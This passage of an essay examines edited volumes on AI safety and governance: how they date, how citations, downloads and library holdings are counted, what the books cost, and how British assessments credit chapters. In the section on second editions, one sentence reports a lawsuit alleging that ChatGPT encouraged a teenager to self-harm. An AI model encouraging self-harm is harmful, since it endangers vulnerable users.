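Luck also plays a part. Smuha and Yeung wrote their chapter for the rival Cambridge handbook, edited by Smuha and published in 2025. They could describe the Act as adopted because their chapter happened to be unfinished when the law passed, and they were still checking references in August 2024. Yeung's part drew heavily on a talk from September 2022, so their chapter also took more than two years from its first ideas to print. Since July 2026, their account of the Act has been partly out of date as well.

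### Whether such a book can have a second edition

Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, raised the same problem at the Sydney launch of *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law* on 28 October 2025. In *Remarks on the launch* (2025), Bell recalled launching a book on Roman law and joking that it would never have a second edition. Bell said of the handbook, "I do not think that there will be a second edition", but for the opposite reason, because the subject was moving so fast. Bell also quoted the handbook's first chapter, where Tom Melham warns that "any account of the frontier would quickly be out of date".

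Chief Justice Bell was joking at the launch, and went on to recommend the book warmly, but the speech shows how figures in a handbook can go out of date. Bell repeated a finding from one of the chapters that language models had given false answers to between 69% and 88% of specific legal questions, and called it a reason for alarm. The figures come from a 2024 study of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. By October 2025 the companies behind all three had replaced them with better models. The general warning that lawyers should check what an AI model tells them was still sound, but the book had helped to keep outdated figures in circulation.

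The usual reply is that concepts and history don't go out of date as quickly as facts. Bell argued similarly that although some of the regulations in the book had already changed since publication, readers would still learn how hard it is to keep rules up to date. The first part explains terms that lawyers and regulators need. A later chapter divides the making of an AI model into five stages, from creating the data to using the finished model, which helps in working out who is liable when something goes wrong. Events can also make a chapter more useful. One contributor had listed encouragement of self-harm among the things a language model might produce, and in August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their child to self-harm.

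The Oxford handbook mostly supports this. Its seven chapters on ethics and political philosophy, which cover subjects such as fairness, accountability and community, should last longest. About eight others are about particular institutions, countries or measurements that keep changing, such as public opinion, financial privacy rules, NATO, and US–China relations. Stix's chapter is one of those, and its history has outlasted its account of the law. Shevlane's GPT-3 examples are old now, but every developer still has to choose whether to release a model, withhold it or control access to it.

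The reply works less well for technical AI safety, where the concepts themselves change, as the differences between Yampolskiy's chapter titles and Burden and colleagues' later overview show.

Publishers can also address the problem by bringing out a different book. Bell named ten other Cambridge handbooks on law and digital technology since 2020, two of them forthcoming, on subjects from algorithms and consumer law to the use of AI in courts. New books on narrower subjects can cover new laws without anyone having to persuade 80 authors to revise their chapters. However, the older volumes remain unrevised, and a student reading one can't easily tell which chapters are still accurate.

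## Whether chapters in edited volumes are cited

Bishop's data came only from her own list of publications. Other researchers have counted citations to tens of thousands of books and hundreds of thousands of chapters, but their averages differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because databases record books differently from journal articles.

### How databases count a chapter

In *Edited Volumes, Monographs and Book Chapters in the Book Citation Index*, Leydesdorff and Felt (2012) counted citations to an eight-chapter volume, published in 2005, that a colleague of theirs in the social sciences had co-edited. They used the Web of Science, a subscription database that had just expanded to cover books and had separate records for the volume and each chapter. The volume's record showed nine citations and the chapter records showed another 21 in total, so anyone who checked only the volume's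 record would have missed 70% of the 30 citations.

The same colleague's monograph had 13 citations, all to the book and none to its four chapters. This difference makes sense, because people tend to cite a monograph as a whole but an edited volume by the chapter they used. Comparing only the records for whole books will therefore usually understate how often edited volumes are cited.

The choice of database also matters. Google Scholar, which is free and covers many more types of document, showed 21 citations to the edited volume instead of nine. The most cited chapter in Google Scholar had 23 citations, while a different chapter came first in the Web of Science, with eight. Scopus, another subscription database, listed 30 documents by the colleague but neither of the books. In the Web of Science, a search for the colleague's work found 28 documents in Amsterdam and 48 in Vienna, because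 the University of Vienna had paid for the parts of the database that cover books and conference proceedings.

These gaps also occur outside books. *Myth busted* (Harzing, 2025), which disputes the belief that most research goes uncited, looks at two short news items that *Science* ran in 1990 and 1991. About 365 articles in the Web of Science cite one or the other, while Google Scholar finds more than 700. Citation counts therefore mean little unless the database and date are given.

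Preprints add another difficulty, because a reader can cite either the free version or the published one. The citation to "Shevlane 2022" in the paper on academics' shortage of computing power could refer to the preprint or to the chapter on Oxford's website, since both have that date. A database that lists the two versions separately splits the citations between them, while one that merges them credits the chapter with all of the preprint's citations, including those from before the book existed. According to the documentation for OpenAlex, a free database of research, a work occasionally has more than one DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to a text, so OpenAlex may merge some versions.

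Some authors try to keep their citations in one place. On the first page of *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, a preprint of a chapter for Edward Elgar's handbook, Schiff (2026) asks readers to cite the published version once it is available. Readers who do so add to the handbook's citation count even if they only downloaded the free preprint and never saw the book, so the count doesn't show where readers found the chapter.

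Databases also make mistakes. Harzing checked all 55 citations that the Web of Science listed for an article by Eugene Garfield, who founded the index behind the database, and found that the database had matched most of them to the wrong article. References to chapters are probably more prone to this, because they contain two titles and two sets of names. Even when a citation is matched correctly, the person citing the text may have misunderstood it. Garfield's article and an earlier letter both corrected the same false claim about uncited research, and 127 articles supposedly cite one or the other. Harzing checked all the citations of Garfield's article and a sample of those of the letter, and concluded that only about 40 of the 127 articles represented the corrections properly.

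### What the large studies found

Torres-Salinas, Robinson-García and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the citation characteristics of books*, dealt with separate records by adding each chapter's citations to its book's total. They covered 28,634 books from 2005 to 2011, using Web of Science data downloaded in May 2012. They classified 12,646 of the books as edited because their records named an editor. The per-chapter figures in the table are the average number of citations per book divided by the average number of chapters per book.

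| Subject | Edited: mean | Edited: median | Edited: per chapter | Other: mean | Other: median | Other: per chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All books | 21.81 | 5 | 1.3 | 7.16 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Science | 35.41 | 7 | 2.1 | 10.16 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Engineering and technology | 12.00 | 4 | 0.75 | 6.21 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Social science | 12.0 | 4 | 0.77 | 7.66 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Arts and humanities | 7.61 | 3 | 0.47 | 5.81 | 2 | 0.61 |

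Edited volumes averaged three times as many citations as other books and did better in every subject, but they also had about two thirds more chapters. In social science, the two kinds of book had the same number of citations per chapter, and in the arts and humanities edited volumes had fewer. Dividing a monograph's citations by its number of chapters is a bit artificial, because nobody writes those chapters as separate works. Still, the comparison suggests that outside the sciences, edited volumes get more citations largely because they have more chapters.

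Citations were also spread unequally across the books, which the averages don't show. Half of the edited volumes had five citations or fewer, so the less cited half had at most about 11% of the total. A typical edited volume had about 16 chapters, so if it had five citations, at least 11 of its chapters had none. For an author deciding whether to write a chapter, these figures are a better guide than the average of 1.3, which a few very successful science books pulled up.

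Technical AI books from those years would mostly have counted as engineering and technology, where the largest series was Springer's Studies in Computational Intelligence. Books on AI governance would mostly have counted as social science. Chapters in both groups averaged about three quarters of a citation each.

There are good reasons not to apply that figure directly to recent books. Torres-Salinas and colleagues used the same cut-off date for every book, and some books had been out for only a few months when they collected the data. The books also came from a time when free copies were less common. Springer, Palgrave and Routledge accounted for half of the database, and 96% of the records were in English. Most importantly, the researchers compared edited volumes with other books, so their figure can't show whether an author would have got more citations by writing a journal article, which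 was Bishop's question.

Leydesdorff and Felt's main figures look far better for chapters. On 31 March 2012, they found 19,017 book chapters in the Web of Science's journal indexes, before adding the new index of books. These chapters had an average of 19.3 citations, about 14 times the figure for edited volumes in the 2013 study. Of the 19,017 chapters, 838 had at least 100 citations and only 30.5% had none.

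Both sets of figures came from the same company's data within about two months, so the gap must come mostly from which chapters they include. Leydesdorff and Felt's chapters were mainly in biomedicine, where citation rates are high. Many also seem to have come from annual review series, which publish long surveys every year and work much like journals. For example, the database labelled 127 of the 302 documents from the *Annual Review of Political Science* as book chapters. Torres-Salinas and colleagues had excluded the publisher of that series because its volumes were cited so differently from ordinary books.

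The most cited chapters fit this explanation. Of the 838 with at least 100 citations, the database also classed 817 as reviews, a label it gave automatically to anything with more than 100 references. So the study shows that researchers will cite a survey heavily even if a database classes it as a book chapter. That is mildly encouraging for handbooks, whose chapters are often surveys. But a one-off handbook lacks an annual review's regular readers, who know when the next volume is due.

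The 30.5% with no citations may also overstate how often chapters go uncited. Harzing traces the belief that most research goes uncited to one of the *Science* news items, which reported that 55% of papers from the early 1980s had no citations after five years. That count included editorials, obituaries and summaries of conference talks, which hardly anyone would expect to be cited. Edited volumes contain similar material, such as forewords and short introductions, and some of Leydesdorff and Felt's chapters were very new. A fair count would leave out the introductions and give each chapter a few years to be cited.

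How often chapters are cited depends heavily on the subject. According to Dunleavy, book chapters accounted for more than one in eight citations in sociology, media studies, history, geography and law in 2013, and for nearly a quarter in philosophy. In the British Academy's figures for 2014, chapters made up between a quarter and a third of the chapters and articles submitted in philosophy. If the two figures are comparable, philosophers cite chapters nearly as readily as articles, but the comparison is rough because one figure covers citations and the other covers work that British universities chose to submit.

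Dunleavy argues more broadly that a chapter in an open-access book is now as visible as an open-access article. He says authors can promote the final text as soon as it comes out, and teachers can add it to a reading list with one link. Both are plausible reasons to expect more citations, but he gives no citation figures from after 2013 to show an increase.

In a more recent study closer to AI safety, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) published what they call the first systematic citation analysis of research on global catastrophic and existential risk. They sorted all 3,437 documents in OpenAlex that mention either term into ten groups, based on how many references the documents shared. This method shows which authors draw on the same literature. It doesn't depend on how often anyone cites a document, so a chapter with no citations could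 be central to a group. The same data could, however, show whether chapters in this field get fewer citations than articles of the same age.

### Counts for the volumes on AI

Nobody seems to have published a chapter-by-chapter citation count for Yampolskiy's 2018 volume or the Oxford handbook, so the median, the range and the top three chapters' share of citations are unknown for both. The few figures that exist mainly show how hard it is to count citations to chapters.

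In September 2024, AMiner, a Chinese database of academic papers, listed Dafoe's overview at the front of the Oxford handbook with one citation. The low count probably has more to do with the database than with the chapter, which opens a major handbook and is by one of the best-known researchers in the field. AMiner shortens the title to "AI Governance", which is also the title of Pay's review of the handbook, and dates the chapter to 2023, though the handbook had been appearing online since early 2022. A program that matches references by title and year could easily miss most of the citations or assign them to another work.

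Rankless' *Kaj Sotala*, a profile based on OpenAlex data, listed nine papers and 161 citations for Sotala in December 2025, or about 18 citations per paper. It gives no separate figure for his chapter in the 2018 volume, and his journal papers may account for nearly all of the citations. Rankless also counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, which leaves out much recent work. It classifies three of the nine papers under space science and extraterrestrial life, although Sotala writes about AI, so a count that selected papers by subject could miss them.

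Other researchers have cited some of the chapters, including Shevlane's and the one by Korinek and Juelfs, but these few examples don't show how common such citations are.

The 2013 study at least gives a baseline. At its average rate for edited volumes in social science, the Oxford handbook's 49 chapters would have about 38 citations in total. At its engineering rate, the 17 commissioned chapters in the 2018 volume would have about 13. Both baselines are almost certainly too low now, because far more people write about AI than wrote about most subjects in 2012, so a book that didn't comfortably exceed them would be doing very badly.

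A proper citation count for the 2018 volume would leave out its 11 reprints. Some were already well known, and a database that merged all versions of a text would credit the book with citations from years before Yampolskiy edited it. For example, Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with printed images had been free on arXiv since 2016 and belongs to a large, active area of machine learning. It could easily have more citations than all 17 commissioned chapters together, but those citations would not help determine whether writing a new chapter for the book was worthwhile.

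The share held by the top three chapters would be worth knowing because a few chapters may account for most of a book's citations. In Leydesdorff and Felt's example, eight chapters had 21 citations in total. One chapter had eight and none of the others had more than four, so the top three must have held between 57% and 76%. An even spread would have given them 38%. In a book with 17 chapters, an even spread would give the top three only 18%. If they held two thirds, most of the contributors would have good reason to agree with Bishop, even if the book's total looked respectable.

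The count would also have to account for free versions, which were already common in 2018. Jilk's chapter was on arXiv two years before the book came out. Sotala summarised his on his own website in February 2018, when it was still forthcoming. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies offered a preprint of the chapter by Steven Umbrello, its managing director, and Angelo De Bellis in *Steven Umbrello Publishes New Chapter On Designing Safe AI*. So readers could learn about all three chapters, and read two in full, before they could buy the book.

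Comparing the citations of chapters with and without preprints is a poor way to measure the effect of posting one, especially in the Oxford handbook, where the two groups cover different subjects. Shevlane's chapter and Whittlestone and Clarke's, which both have preprints, are about powerful AI models and the large-scale effects of AI. Researchers on those subjects often read arXiv and publish a great deal. Chapters on social security rulings or smart cities have different readers, who are probably slower to cite them and many of whom never look at arXiv. Even if the chapters with preprints had ten times as many citations, their subjects could explain most of the difference.

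The authors also differ. Someone at a well-connected institute is likely to know about preprints, have colleagues who will share one, and get more citations with or without it. Authors may also be more willing to post a chapter if they think it is one of their best. Comparing chapters within the same section of the handbook would reduce differences in subject, and comparing each author's chapter with their other papers, as Bishop did, would reduce differences in fame. Either method would leave few chapters to compare.

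For a few chapters, publication dates offer a cleaner test of whether the book added citations. Any citation to Jilk's proof from before the summer of 2018 must have come from the preprint, because the book didn't exist yet. If citations continued at the same rate after the book appeared, it probably added little. If they rose sharply and stayed high, the book may have helped, though interest in AI safety was growing anyway. The test works much less well for the Oxford handbook, whose chapters started appearing online within a month of Shevlane's preprint.

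### Three early texts that became standard references

Defenders of edited volumes can point to early texts that almost everyone in AI safety knows, especially Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter on ethics. All three have appeared in books, but readers could also get them elsewhere.

Omohundro's paper is the weakest example because it appeared in conference proceedings, which aren't edited volumes in the usual sense. IOS Press published the proceedings, from a conference on artificial general intelligence, in February 2008. A free copy was on his website before then. The page for *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) is dated 30 November 2007, and the version it now offers is from 25 January 2008. He gave the talk in Memphis on 3 March. A year later, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) offered a transcript with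 the slides and links to a volunteer's video of the talk on three websites.

People who cite Omohundro's paper often name the proceedings but link to the free copy. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* page, for example, gives the conference volume as the source and links to Omohundro's website. Databases that count references don't distinguish these citations from ones that send readers to the book itself.

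The 2018 reprint seems to have mattered less than mentions elsewhere, though the evidence is thin. In December 2018, a few months after Yampolskiy's volume appeared, a blogger for a research project at Utrecht University criticised the paper in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). The blogger had found the paper through an article on the news site Vox rather than the reprint, and noted that Bostrom discusses it in *Superintelligence*. Burden and colleagues, writing five years later, cited the original proceedings.

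Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) marked their free draft of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* as a chapter for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* and expected the book to come out that year. Cambridge University Press put the chapter online on 5 July 2014, according to its record for *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014), and charged for access.

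*LINK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed people to the draft during the three years before the handbook was published. One reader gave public feedback on the draft, asking whether the audience would know the term "instrumental rationality", pointing out a missing word on page 10 and suggesting that a controversial claim on page 15 be cut.

The free copy stayed in use after the book came out. When MIRI announced the handbook in June 2014, it linked to a free PDF. Bostrom's institute in Oxford gave the full Cambridge reference, with page numbers, in its list of publications, but linked to the copy on his website (Bostrom and Yudkowsky). In 2022, another copy, hosted by MIRI, still described the chapter as forthcoming (Bostrom and Yudkowsky). Anyone who copied that reference would have cited an eight-year-old chapter as forthcoming, and a database might well have failed to match the citation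 to the published chapter.

It may be possible to work out which version people used. The draft's abstract opens with a short sentence about the ethical issues that thinking machines raise and explains them in a second, while Cambridge's summary joins the two sentences. MIRI used the draft's wording even when announcing the book. If the full texts differ in similar ways, someone could check which version the quotations in later papers match. References dated 2011 would be another clue. This would take one person a few weeks and would give a better answer than any citation count.

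Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", is the best case for edited volumes. He wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and it was one of the two chapters mentioned in Muehlhauser's informal survey of what had influenced people. But MIRI also offered it free on its website, and Muehlhauser didn't report which version people had read. OpenAlex's yearly figures go back only ten years and miss most of the chapter's first decade, so counting its early citations would require another source.

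Looking only at famous chapters also overstates how often chapters are cited. *Global Catastrophic Risks* has 22 chapters and *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* has 15. Many of these may have few citations, but nobody uses those as examples. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also had large online followings, which most handbook contributors don't have.

The free copies probably brought these texts most of their readers. They appeared before the books in at least two of the three cases, and they were the versions other websites linked to. But citation counts don't measure the editors' role in getting chapters written. Yudkowsky wrote his chapter because Bostrom and Ćirković were putting together a book on global catastrophes, and the draft on ethics names the Cambridge handbook and its editors under the title. Without those editors, two of the three texts might not exist, or might have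 been blog posts.

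## Who can get the volumes and how much they are read

Defenders of handbooks point out that citation counts miss the students and practitioners who read a chapter but never publish anything that could cite it. Counts can also overstate readership, since a researcher can copy a reference from someone else's bibliography without opening the book. Sales, library holdings, views, downloads and course reading lists are slightly better evidence of reading, but none of them measures it directly.

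### What each figure measures

Sales are the easiest measure to interpret. The open-access press punctum books, which publishes its own figures, points out that its sales are easy to compare because each is of one printed book. But a sold copy might have fifty readers in a busy library or none on a professor's shelf. Most academic publishers also don't publish sales figures for individual titles. A library's catalogue shows only that the library can offer the book, which may have come in a package with hundreds of others.

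COUNTER, the standard that libraries prefer for online usage statistics, separates "investigations" from "requests". Looking at a book's summary counts only as an investigation, while opening or downloading the text counts as both. So a book can have many investigations even if hardly anyone has opened it.

A request doesn't prove that anyone read the text. Metrics Toolkit's *Downloads, Books and Book Chapters* treats a download as a sign that someone intends to use a text. Oxford's online books also carry an Altmetric Attention Score, which Digital Science describes as a weighted count of mentions. Wide sharing can give a chapter a high score even if few people finish it, and students who read it every year may add nothing to the score if they don't post about it.

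### What the volumes cost

The prices below come from publishers, booksellers and trade listings. Shops may charge less.

| Volume | Publisher | Version | Price | Date of listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford handbook | Oxford University Press | Hardback, US | $220 | April 2024 |
| Oxford handbook | Oxford University Press | London bookshop | £142.50 | July 2026 |
| Oxford handbook | Oxford University Press | E-book, Germany | €157.99 | June 2026 |
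| Oxford handbook | Oxford University Press | Hardback, India | 2,450 rupees | October 2025 |
| 2018 volume | Routledge | Digital | $64.95, $180 or $240 | Undated |
| 2018 volume | Routledge | Paperback, US | $68.99 | June 2026 |
| *The Era of Global Risk* | Open Book Publishers | EPUB (PDF is free) | £5.99 | August 2026 |

The Indian edition of the Oxford handbook cost less than 30 US dollars at the time, about an eighth of the American list price. Oxford sells it only for the Indian market, so it doesn't help a student in Kenya.

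The trade listing gives three digital prices for the 2018 volume, all for the same format and without explanation. The higher two may be for libraries, or for licences that let several people read the book at once. Individuals can now buy the paperback for about the lowest digital price, but the seller prints it on demand and warns that shipping can take up to six weeks.

*An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) collects 23 chapters, some of them reprints, by researchers in and around the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It is a companion to *The Era of Global Risk*. Anyone can download both books free from OAPEN, an online library of open-access academic books, and their licences allow people to share copies for non-commercial purposes. A German bookseller listed a printed copy of the 716-page anthology at €155.30 in June 2026, almost as much as the Oxford e-book.

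The price of a book that isn't open access hardly matters to people at a university that subscribes. Princeton lists Oxford University Press's handbook as part of Oxford Handbooks Online, so its students can read a chapter without buying the book. Independent researchers, small non-profits, officials without a good library, and people at universities that can't afford the subscription have to buy it. That is a drawback in AI safety, where many people work outside universities.

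According to the OA Books Toolkit, Springer Nature reported in 2017 that open-access books had more than seven times as many downloads as closed ones in their first year. Springer Nature sells open-access publishing, and the free books may have differed from the others in subject or in how hard their authors promoted them. People also download free books more casually. Still, the gap is large enough that some of it probably reflects extra reading. The toolkit also cites a 2017 study in which institutions in the Global South were relatively heavy users of open-access books on JSTOR, a digital library. This fits the idea that free copies help most where subscriptions are hardest to afford.

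### Usage of the two open-access volumes

By October 2025, about 26 months after publication, people had downloaded Open Book Publishers' *The Era of Global Risk* 82 times through Unglue.it, a website that links to free e-books. *An Anthology of Global Risk* had 23 downloads there by December 2025, about 15 months after publication. That is roughly three downloads a month for the first book and one and a half for the second. Both numbers are small, but Unglue.it is a minor host and hardly anyone needs it to get either book. OAPEN and Open Book Publishers show usage for each title on their own pages, and the publisher's figures include Google Books.

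Adding those figures together would be a mistake, because each host counts different things. The definitions below come from OAPEN and Thoth's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to a dashboard of book usage data.

| Host | What it counts | Repeated use by one person |
|---|---|---|
| Open Book Publishers' website | Downloads | Counts once within 30 minutes |
| Google Books | Visits to a book | Every visit counts |
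| OAPEN | Requests for the full text, such as PDF downloads | Two clicks within 30 seconds count once |
| JSTOR | Views and downloads of single chapters | Every one counts |
| OpenEdition | Views of chapter pages, and downloads of whole books | Every one counts |

Getting all of Beard and Hobson's anthology takes one download from OAPEN, but at least 23 from a host that offers only chapters. A book with many short chapters will therefore look more popular on such a host than a book with a few long ones. Open Book Publishers' *What We Talk About When We Talk About… Book Usage Data* calls a combined total a "fruit salad" and explains why the press stopped showing one at the top of each book's page. For the same visits to one of the press's books over a year, COUNTER gave a figure 25% higher than Google Analytics, because COUNTER ends a session sooner and so records more of them.

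The publisher's figures for these two books have a large gap. Open Book Publishers withdrew its online PDF reader in 2021. In July 2023, a month before *The Era of Global Risk* came out, it also lost its means of tracking people who read its books as web pages, according to its *Our reach*. Its counts leave out anyone who has read either book in a browser on its site since then without downloading it, and anyone who got the file from a colleague or an author's website. The press says its figures are lower than actual usage, and for these two books that is surely right.

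Usage trends can be misleading, as figures for another book show. In Open Book Publishers' *Metrics report* for *Beyond Price*, a 2015 book of essays on birth and death, online use falls from 4,265 in 2020 to 581 in 2023. Much of that drop came from the loss of the PDF reader, which had supplied 1,541 of the 2020 figure. Google Books views then jumped from 525 in 2023 to 9,518 in 2024, with no explanation. A popular course may have assigned the book, or the views may have come from bots. The report also adds views, sessions and users from five sources to get a total of 41,398, although these measures are not comparable by the publisher's own standard.

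Figures for whole books are also a poor measure of interest in AI. Only two of the ten numbered chapters in *The Era of Global Risk* have AI in their titles, one on the history of AI safety and one on military AI. Beard and Hobson's anthology has at least three chapters on AI, including one on early warning signs of AI progress. A download of the whole PDF counts the same whether the reader wants the chapter on biosecurity or the history of AI safety.

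Universities can't easily fill the gap from their own records. Open Book Publishers' *COUNTER Metrics*, a blog post from February 2020, argues that library statistics are a poor measure of how much a university uses open-access books, because readers can get them without going through the library. A librarian who used those statistics to compare the Oxford handbook with *The Era of Global Risk*, which is free, could easily conclude that the free book had fewer readers even if it had more.

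### Finding a single chapter

Even a free chapter can be hard to find. To test Bishop's joke about burying one's work, Juleah Swanson, a librarian at the University of Colorado Boulder, searched for 1,500 chapters in Google Scholar, the Web of Science's book index and a database called Dimensions (*“Unbury” the Book Chapter?*, 2026). The chapters came from 90 edited volumes on library and information science, all with a 2015 copyright date. Half were in none of the three. Google Scholar had 737 chapters, while the other two had 7% and 9% of them.

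Google Scholar had at least one chapter from all but about a dozen of the 90 books, so most of the chapters it lacked were probably in books it had partly covered. This weakens the argument that people who come for one chapter will discover the others. Swanson had also hoped to find out whether free chapters get more citations than closed ones, but too much of the sample was missing to tell.

The main AI volumes should be covered better than the books in Swanson's study because they come from larger publishers, such as Oxford, Springer and Routledge. Many of the missing chapters were in books from small presses or the American Library Association, which had no titles in the two subscription databases. But a large publisher doesn't guarantee full coverage, since none of the three sources covered all of the relevant books from De Gruyter, a big academic publisher. Coverage may also have improved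 since Swanson finished the Google Scholar searches in April 2022.

Part of the problem is how publishers identify books. Each format of a book gets its own ISBN, the number booksellers use, whereas a DOI stays the same across formats and can belong to a single chapter. OAPEN's record for Open Book Publishers' *The Era of Global Risk* has six ISBNs and one DOI. Swanson searched the two subscription databases by ISBN and acknowledged that the choice of number could affect the results. Swanson recommends that publishers give every chapter in an e-book its own DOI.

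Small errors in the data that publishers send out can also make a chapter harder to find. In August 2026, the record that Google received for *The Era of Global Risk* listed the book's chapters, so a search for a chapter title could match it. But the list left out the authors' names and cut off the fourth chapter's title after "Global Justice and Global". A search for Burden, Clarke or Whittlestone would not match the list, even though they wrote the chapter on AI safety.

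Library catalogues have the packaging problem that Anderson described. A student who searched the British Library's catalogue for "value learning" might not find Soares's chapter in Routledge's 2018 volume unless the library had added the table of contents to the record. The University of Patras in Greece imported its record of Open Book Publishers' book from OAPEN, and the record's heading is the name of the PDF file, a 13-digit number. The real title is further down, so a search should still find the book, but few people browsing would stop to look at it.

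That record also shows why a count of library holdings can mislead. Patras could list the book without buying anything, whereas Texas A&M University lists a printed copy of Open Book Publishers' volume, which someone probably paid for. In January 2025 a shared catalogue for Bavarian libraries listed three libraries under Oxford University Press's printed handbook. Other libraries in the region may well have had it online, and the catalogue doesn't show whether anyone had borrowed a printed copy.

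### Closed chapters and course reading lists

Reading is hardest to measure for the closed books. Bloomsbury Collections' *Altmetric* page offers view and download counters for open-access titles, with separate download counts for chapters and whole books. If every publisher also did this for closed titles, it would be easy to see whether people open the Oxford handbook's chapters on AI safety more often than those on smart cities. The counts would need careful labels, because a "view" of a closed chapter could come from someone who read the summary and left at the paywall. They would also miss people who read a printed copy or a preprint, and no public count can show whether anyone besides a few reviewers read the whole 2018 volume.

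Course reading lists would be better evidence of whether handbooks reach newcomers. Swanson notes that a chapter may find more readers than a journal article if teachers adopt the book for a course, but this is a general point made without figures. It doesn't show how often AI safety and governance courses assigned any of these volumes in 2025 and 2026.

A count of those courses should record which version each teacher links to. Few teachers would make students buy a $220 hardback for one week's reading. Most would probably assign single chapters through the library or use preprints where they exist. A link to the preprint of Shevlane's chapter would show that a teacher values the text, but it would be only weak evidence that they value the handbook. Assigning a chapter with no preprint would be stronger evidence, especially if the course were open to people without access to a university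 library.

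## Whether publishing in these volumes brings academic standing

A book could bring academic standing to its chapter authors, its editors, or the field it covers. The evidence is best for chapter authors, because British universities submit their research to a national assessment that publishes much of its data. It is weakest for the field, because nearly all the possible evidence of a benefit has another plausible explanation.

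### How British assessors treat chapters

In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics grade a selection of each university department's publications, from one star for work recognised nationally to four for world-leading work. The grades affect how much public money the university gets. Allen and Heath note in *Reputations and research quality in British political science* that England's 2012 formula paid three times as much for four-star work as for three-star work, and nothing for anything lower. A decent chapter graded two stars therefore brought the university no money.

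Many academics believe that assessment panels mark chapters down. Webster (2020), in *In Defense of the Edited Collection*, describes a fear that authors and editors are penalized for the format "before even a word is read", but sees no evidence that this happens.

The panels also deny that the place of publication affected their scores. The arts and humanities panel, in REF 2021's *Overview report by Main Panel D and Sub-panels 25 to 34* (2022), says that it used no citation data, favoured no publisher and found world-leading research in every type of output. The law panel gives a similar assurance in REF 2021's *Overview report by Main Panel C and Sub-panels 13 to 24* (2022). Kerridge, in *Beware those drawing parallels between this year’s results and REF 2014*, agrees that the panels judged the work itself, since articles from "top" journals often fell well short of top marks. Chapters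 will still be eligible in the next REF, according to the British International Studies Association's *Cultivating conformity or promoting pluralism?* (2026).

Outsiders can't check these assurances directly because the assessors don't publish grades for individual works or even an average grade for chapters. Researchers have instead looked at whether departments that submitted more chapters did better or worse.

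Allen and Heath did this for politics, using 59 submissions to the 2008 assessment, in which chapters made up 14% of the work. Departments with a larger share of chapters tended to get more one-star grades, with a correlation of 0.32 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The pattern came from chapters published outside ten leading university presses, for which the correlation was 0.45, while chapters from those ten had no significant relationship with grades. The ten include Oxford and Cambridge but not Springer, Routledge or Edward Elgar, so on this evidence a chapter in the Oxford handbook looks safer than one in Yampolskiy's book. However, the list comes from a 1999 survey of American political scientists, so it is only a rough guide to British assessors' views in 2008.

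In 2008, submitting more chapters went with better grades in law, unlike in politics, where it went with worse ones. *Thirty Years of Legal Research*, by Johnson and Gibson, studied 30,028 pieces of work from six assessments. It found that law schools that submitted a larger share of chapters tended to get better results in 1996, 2001 and 2008. This relationship was stronger than the one for whole books by the same author or authors, but it disappeared in 2014 and 2021.

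Neither result shows how assessors graded any single chapter. A weak politics department may submit many chapters because its staff can't publish in the best journals, and its articles may have earned the one-star grades. A strong law school may get more invitations to write chapters.

The universities' choices of what to submit are more revealing. The table shows how many chapters they submitted for every 100 journal articles, based on British Academy counts for the 2014 assessment and REF 2021 counts for the later one.

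| Subject | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Classics | 129 | 93 |
| Philosophy | 39 | 21 |
| Law | 35 | 29 |
| Politics | 13 | 4 |
| Economics | 1 | 0.4 |

In 2014 most researchers had to submit four pieces of work. In 2021 the average was 2.5, so universities could leave out more of what they considered weak. They cut chapters faster than articles in all five subjects. In politics the figure had been 23 as recently as 2008.

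In *Illustrating the special importance of books to the Arts and Humanities*, Tanner (2016) wrote that the 2014 submissions didn't support the "fabled death of the book chapter". Chapters made up about a quarter of the work submitted in the arts and humanities that year, but only 17% in 2021. The most likely explanation for the drop is that universities consider chapters a risk, whatever the panels say, though academics may also have been writing fewer of them, and the new rules encouraged universities to submit more monographs.

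### Hiring and promotion

An assessment panel reads the work, but a hiring committee with a hundred applications may read little more than the publication lists. Allen and Heath think political scientists judge candidates partly by what they have published and where, though reading a candidate's work can greatly change that judgment. So a good chapter in an obscure book could do well with a panel and still not help its author get a job.

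Webster reports that people often assume committees look down on chapters. Like Webster's survey, this is evidence about what academics believe, not about what committees do. Researchers could settle the question fairly cheaply by sending committees pairs of CVs identical except that one lists a journal article and the other a chapter with the same title.

The choice is easier for technical work on AI safety because, according to the British Academy, the most selective computer science conferences carry considerable prestige. British universities submitted few chapters in computer science in 2014 compared with conference papers and journal articles. A doctoral student who publishes an alignment experiment in an edited volume gives up a credential that computer science departments would recognise. A lawyer or philosopher writing about AI governance gives up much less. Political scientists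 and economists, who also write many of the governance chapters, are now closer to computer scientists in how much they give up.

All these figures are for British universities. Many people in AI safety work for AI companies or safety non-profits, which have no reason to care how a REF panel would grade a chapter.

### Credit for editors

Editors get more esteem than formal credit. The British Academy calls an invitation to edit a handbook a mark of professional esteem, but publishers invite people who already have it. Bostrom, for example, already led an institute at Oxford when *Global Catastrophic Risks* came out.

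In the REF, editors earn credit only for research that the assessors can see. The edited books that scored highest in REF 2021 had introductions that made a distinctive argument, which the chapters then developed. Others had introductions that gave a general overview and summarised the chapters. Where the panel could see no sign of the editor's role, it ignored the editing and graded only the editor's own chapter.

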